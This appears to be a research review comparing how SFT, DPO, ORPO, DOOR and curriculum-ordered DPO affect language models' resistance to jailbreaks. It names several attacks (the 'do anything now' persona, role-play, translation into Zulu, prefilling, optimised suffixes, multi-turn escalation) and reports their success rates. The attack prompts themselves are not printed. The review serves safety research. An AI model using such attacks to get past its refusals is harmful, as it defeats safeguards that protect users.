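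The researchers tested SFT, DPO, ORPO and three variants of SFT. Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour before each prompt. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will misbehave only when asked. KL-regularised fine-tuning penalises drift from the original model. The researchers attacked the resulting models with five StrongREJECT jailbreaks: the cheerful opening, the "do anything now" persona, role-play, the encyclopaedia article and translation into Zulu.

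After training on 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of mathematics, attack success rates were similar under all six objectives. They diverged between 200,000 and 400,000 tokens. The rate rose fastest under SFT, DPO followed a similar path, and ORPO had the lowest rate. At 800,000 tokens, the rate was 8.7% for ORPO and 9.3% for inoculation prompting.

The paper's averages over all training lengths make the separation look much less dramatic:

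| Objective | School mathematics | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| KL-regularised | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |

The 95% intervals extend 1 to 2 points either side, so no objective is clearly better or worse than the others in the last three columns. In the mathematics column, SFT did better on average than inoculation prompting and KL regularisation, which the paper recommends for limiting the damage. An average like this could mask a late rise under SFT, but only if SFT had done better earlier.

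DPO and ORPO are the best-matched pair in the study. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave both the same preferred answers and put unsafe answers among the rejected ones, so both had a safety signal that plain SFT lacked. ORPO was ahead by 2.3 points in mathematics, and the two were within 0.6 points of each other elsewhere. They hypothesize that ORPO's SFT term anchors the model while DPO lets it drift. ORPO may also have preserved more safety partly because its model learned less, since at 800,000 tokens it solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems and the inoculated model solved 73.5%. Comparing objectives at equal task accuracy, rather than after equal numbers of tokens, would help settle this.

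Their published formula for DPO also omits the reference model. This may be shorthand, but if they trained without it, their DPO lacked the term that keeps the new model close to the old one.

### What the DPO gradient teaches about refusal

There is a mathematical reason to expect DPO and SFT to teach refusal differently, even from the same examples. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, worked it out from the gradient of the DPO loss. Let y⁺ be a refusal and y⁻ a harmful answer, and let

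r(y) = π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

be how much more likely an answer has become since training began. A training step then moves the model in the direction

β · w · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ], with w = r(y⁻)^β / ( r(y⁺)^β + r(y⁻)^β )

The term in brackets makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The weight w sets the size of the step. At the start, both ratios are 1 and w is 0.5. As the gap between the ratios widens, w shrinks towards zero and learning from that pair almost stops.

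Only the gap matters, though, and the model can widen it just by making the harmful answer less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refusal and the harmful answer each start at a probability of 20%, and that training lowers the refusal to 10% and the harmful answer to 0.001%. The ratios to their starting probabilities are 0.5 and 0.00005, which differ by a factor of 10,000. With β at 0.5, which Zhao and colleagues used, w is 1/101, or about 0.01. The DPO loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.01, so by that measure training has nearly finished, yet the model gives that refusal half as often as before. The remaining 90% of the probability is on answers outside the pair, some of which may also be harmful.

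SFT on the same refusal moves the model in the direction ∇log π(y⁺|x), without the weight w. In this example, the SFT loss would have risen from 1.6 to 2.3, and training would have raised the refusal's probability again. The SFT gradient also shrinks, but only as that probability approaches 100%.

DPO can make a refusal less likely, but it doesn't have to. If a model could adjust each answer separately, raising the refusal's score and lowering the other answer's would always make the refusal more likely. A refusal can lose probability only because answers share the same weights, so an update aimed at one affects others. Zhao and colleagues derive this as a possibility and find signs of it in trained models. After a harmful opening, their DPO model gave the words of a refusal an even lower probability than the original model did.

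They designed a replacement, DOOR, that separates the two jobs. For each request, it minimises

−log π(y⁺ | x, first k tokens of y⁻) − (2/β) · log σ( −β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

The first term of the training objective is SFT on refusals that follow a harmful opening of random length, and the second makes the complete harmful answer less likely. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 400 safety examples and 400 ordinary ones. The SFT comparison also included refusals after harmful openings. The multi-turn attack starts with a harmless conversation and escalates.

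| Model | Further training | Prefilling ASR | GCG suffix ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| | SFT | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% |
| | DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% |
| | DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 34.6% | 19.0% | 55.4% |
| | SFT | 1.0% | 15.6% | 50.5% |
| | DPO | 6.0% | 14.8% | 44.6% |
| | DOOR | 0.9% | 10.6% | 52.5% |

The prefilling results fit the argument. DPO left Llama three times as vulnerable as SFT did, and Gemma six times as vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether the DPO models in their main results also trained on harmful openings, and a difference in that training alone could produce the gap. But they also ran both methods with and without the openings, and found that DPO benefited less from them.

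The suffix results don't fit nearly as well. DPO and SFT scored within a point of each other on both models, with DPO slightly ahead. If SFT teaches refusal more firmly, suffixes that have to overcome the refusal should have worked better on the DPO models. One reason may be that the researchers searched for suffixes on the original models and reused them on every trained version. Since a little further training can stop suffixes from transferring, this test may have been too weak to tell the two methods apart.

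All of these models had also finished their developers' own safety training before the experiment began. The experiment therefore measured the effect of further SFT or DPO, which could differ from the effect of either on a model that has never learned to refuse.

### The same DPO pairs in a different order

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found that models trained with DPO on the same pairs differed greatly in how well they resisted attacks. The choice of algorithm therefore does not determine robustness by itself.

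They first had to clean the pairs. Using GPT-4o-mini to label the answers in two popular preference datasets, they found that 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, because "preferred" means only the safer of the two. In the single-turn part of HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. A model can therefore be preference-trained on a well-known safety dataset and still get little clear training in refusal. Shen and colleagues used a translated version of HH-RLHF for the Llama models in their language experiments, which may be one reason their RLHF improved safety so little.

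Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. They then trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B from which other people had removed the ability to refuse. To rank the pairs by difficulty, they had each untrained model answer every request, turned the texts into vectors e with a small language model, and calculated

m = cos(e_model, e⁺) − cos(e_model, e⁻)

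The Staged-Competence method sorts the pairs from easy to hard and splits them into three stages. A pair is easy if the model's own answer already resembles the safe one. Within each stage, training draws from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and grows to include the rest. After each stage, the trained model becomes the reference model π₀ for the next.

They also tested versions with only some of these changes, using three random seeds for each:

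| Version of DPO | Order of pairs | Reference model | Llama, suffixes | Llama, prefilling | Qwen, suffixes | Yi, suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | Fixed | 23.6% | 41.6% | 31.6% | 16.4% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 18.1% | 36.3% | 29.4% | 9.3% |
| Growing pool | Easy to hard, easier pairs drawn more often | Fixed | 14.3% | 35.4% | 21.7% | 7.7% |
| Three stages | Easy to hard by stage, random within each | Updated twice | 16.8% | 36.9% | 34.3% | 7.1% |
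| Staged-Competence | Three stages, growing pool in each | Updated twice | 10.4% | 29.1% | 13.4% | 2.7% |

On Llama, the full method cut suffix success from 23.6% to 10.4%. Both versions used the same pairs, form of loss and number of updates, except that Yi had slightly fewer updates under the full method. Ordering the data alone lowered Llama's rate only to 18.1%, so it doesn't explain the whole drop. The growing pool also changes how often the model sees each pair, and updating the reference model changes the loss, since π₀ is part of the DPO formula.

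The gradient argument suggests why those updates might matter. When the current model becomes the new reference, both ratios return to 1 and the weight w returns to 0.5, so pairs that had nearly stopped affecting training would affect it again if they were sampled again. New pairs also start at a weight of 0.5. Kumar and colleagues saw the gap between safe and unsafe answers jump at each stage boundary and end up about 2.5 times as wide as under standard DPO. Resetting the reference also lets the final model drift further from where it started, and it isn't a reliable remedy by itself. On Qwen, the version with updates but random order within each stage cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 60.0% to 43.0%, but did no better than standard DPO against suffix attacks.

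The study also suggests that DPO doesn't have to be shallow. At positions 20 to 100 of a harmful answer, standard DPO lowered the log-probability of each token by 3.3 on average, and Staged-Competence lowered it by 9.0. Both methods used the same form of loss, so the depth of training depends on how developers run DPO as well as on the loss function.

Kumar and colleagues sorted plain harmful requests by type of harm and compared types that were rare in training with common ones. A model trained with standard DPO gave harmful answers to 29.7% of requests of the rare types and 16.5% of the common types, as one would expect if thin coverage leaves gaps in safety training. The Staged-Competence schedule reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the rare types had the larger drop in percentage points, but both rates fell by about three quarters, so the schedule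 made the model safer overall without closing the relative gap between rare and common harms.

As in the DOOR experiments, the suffixes came from a search on another version of the model. One attack, however, searched directly against each trained model. Across all five attacks and three models, the average success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%.

### What no one has yet isolated

None of these four studies fills in the two-by-two table. Nguyen and colleagues start from base models but give ORPO more safety data. Zhao and colleagues keep the requests closer to equal but start from finished chat models. None of the four independently varies the algorithm and whether the safety data includes jailbreak prompts, the comparison most relevant to Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna.

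The largest gap is online RLHF, in which the model writes new answers throughout training. Claims about Llama 2 Chat's robustness are partly claims about this method, but DPO and ORPO learn from fixed pairs. Nguyen and colleagues left online methods out because the training data would change as the model changed. Exact matching is therefore impossible, but a researcher could match the data fairly closely by fitting the reward model to the same pairs used for DPO and running RLHF on the same requests from the same SFT checkpoint. She could then use SFT to train another copy of that checkpoint on the highest-scoring answers from the RLHF run. If that copy were as robust as the RLHF model, the answers would explain the benefit. If it were less robust, the difference would have to come from how RLHF uses the answers, including what the model learns from the low-scoring ones.

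In the red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues, the largest RLHF model was about as hard to attack as a prompted model with answers filtered using the same preference model. This suggests that the preference model mattered more than RLHF itself. But filtering leaves the weights unchanged, and the workers attacked through conversation, so the result doesn't show how well either model would have resisted a suffix search.

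A proper test would also need several training runs per cell, because the standard deviation across seeds in Kumar and colleagues' experiments reached 5.8 points on one suffix test. It would need a new suffix search on each model, since a model that resists suffixes found on another model may still be vulnerable to suffixes found on itself. Each model should also be tested on harmless tasks to avoid mistaking a damaged model for a safe one.
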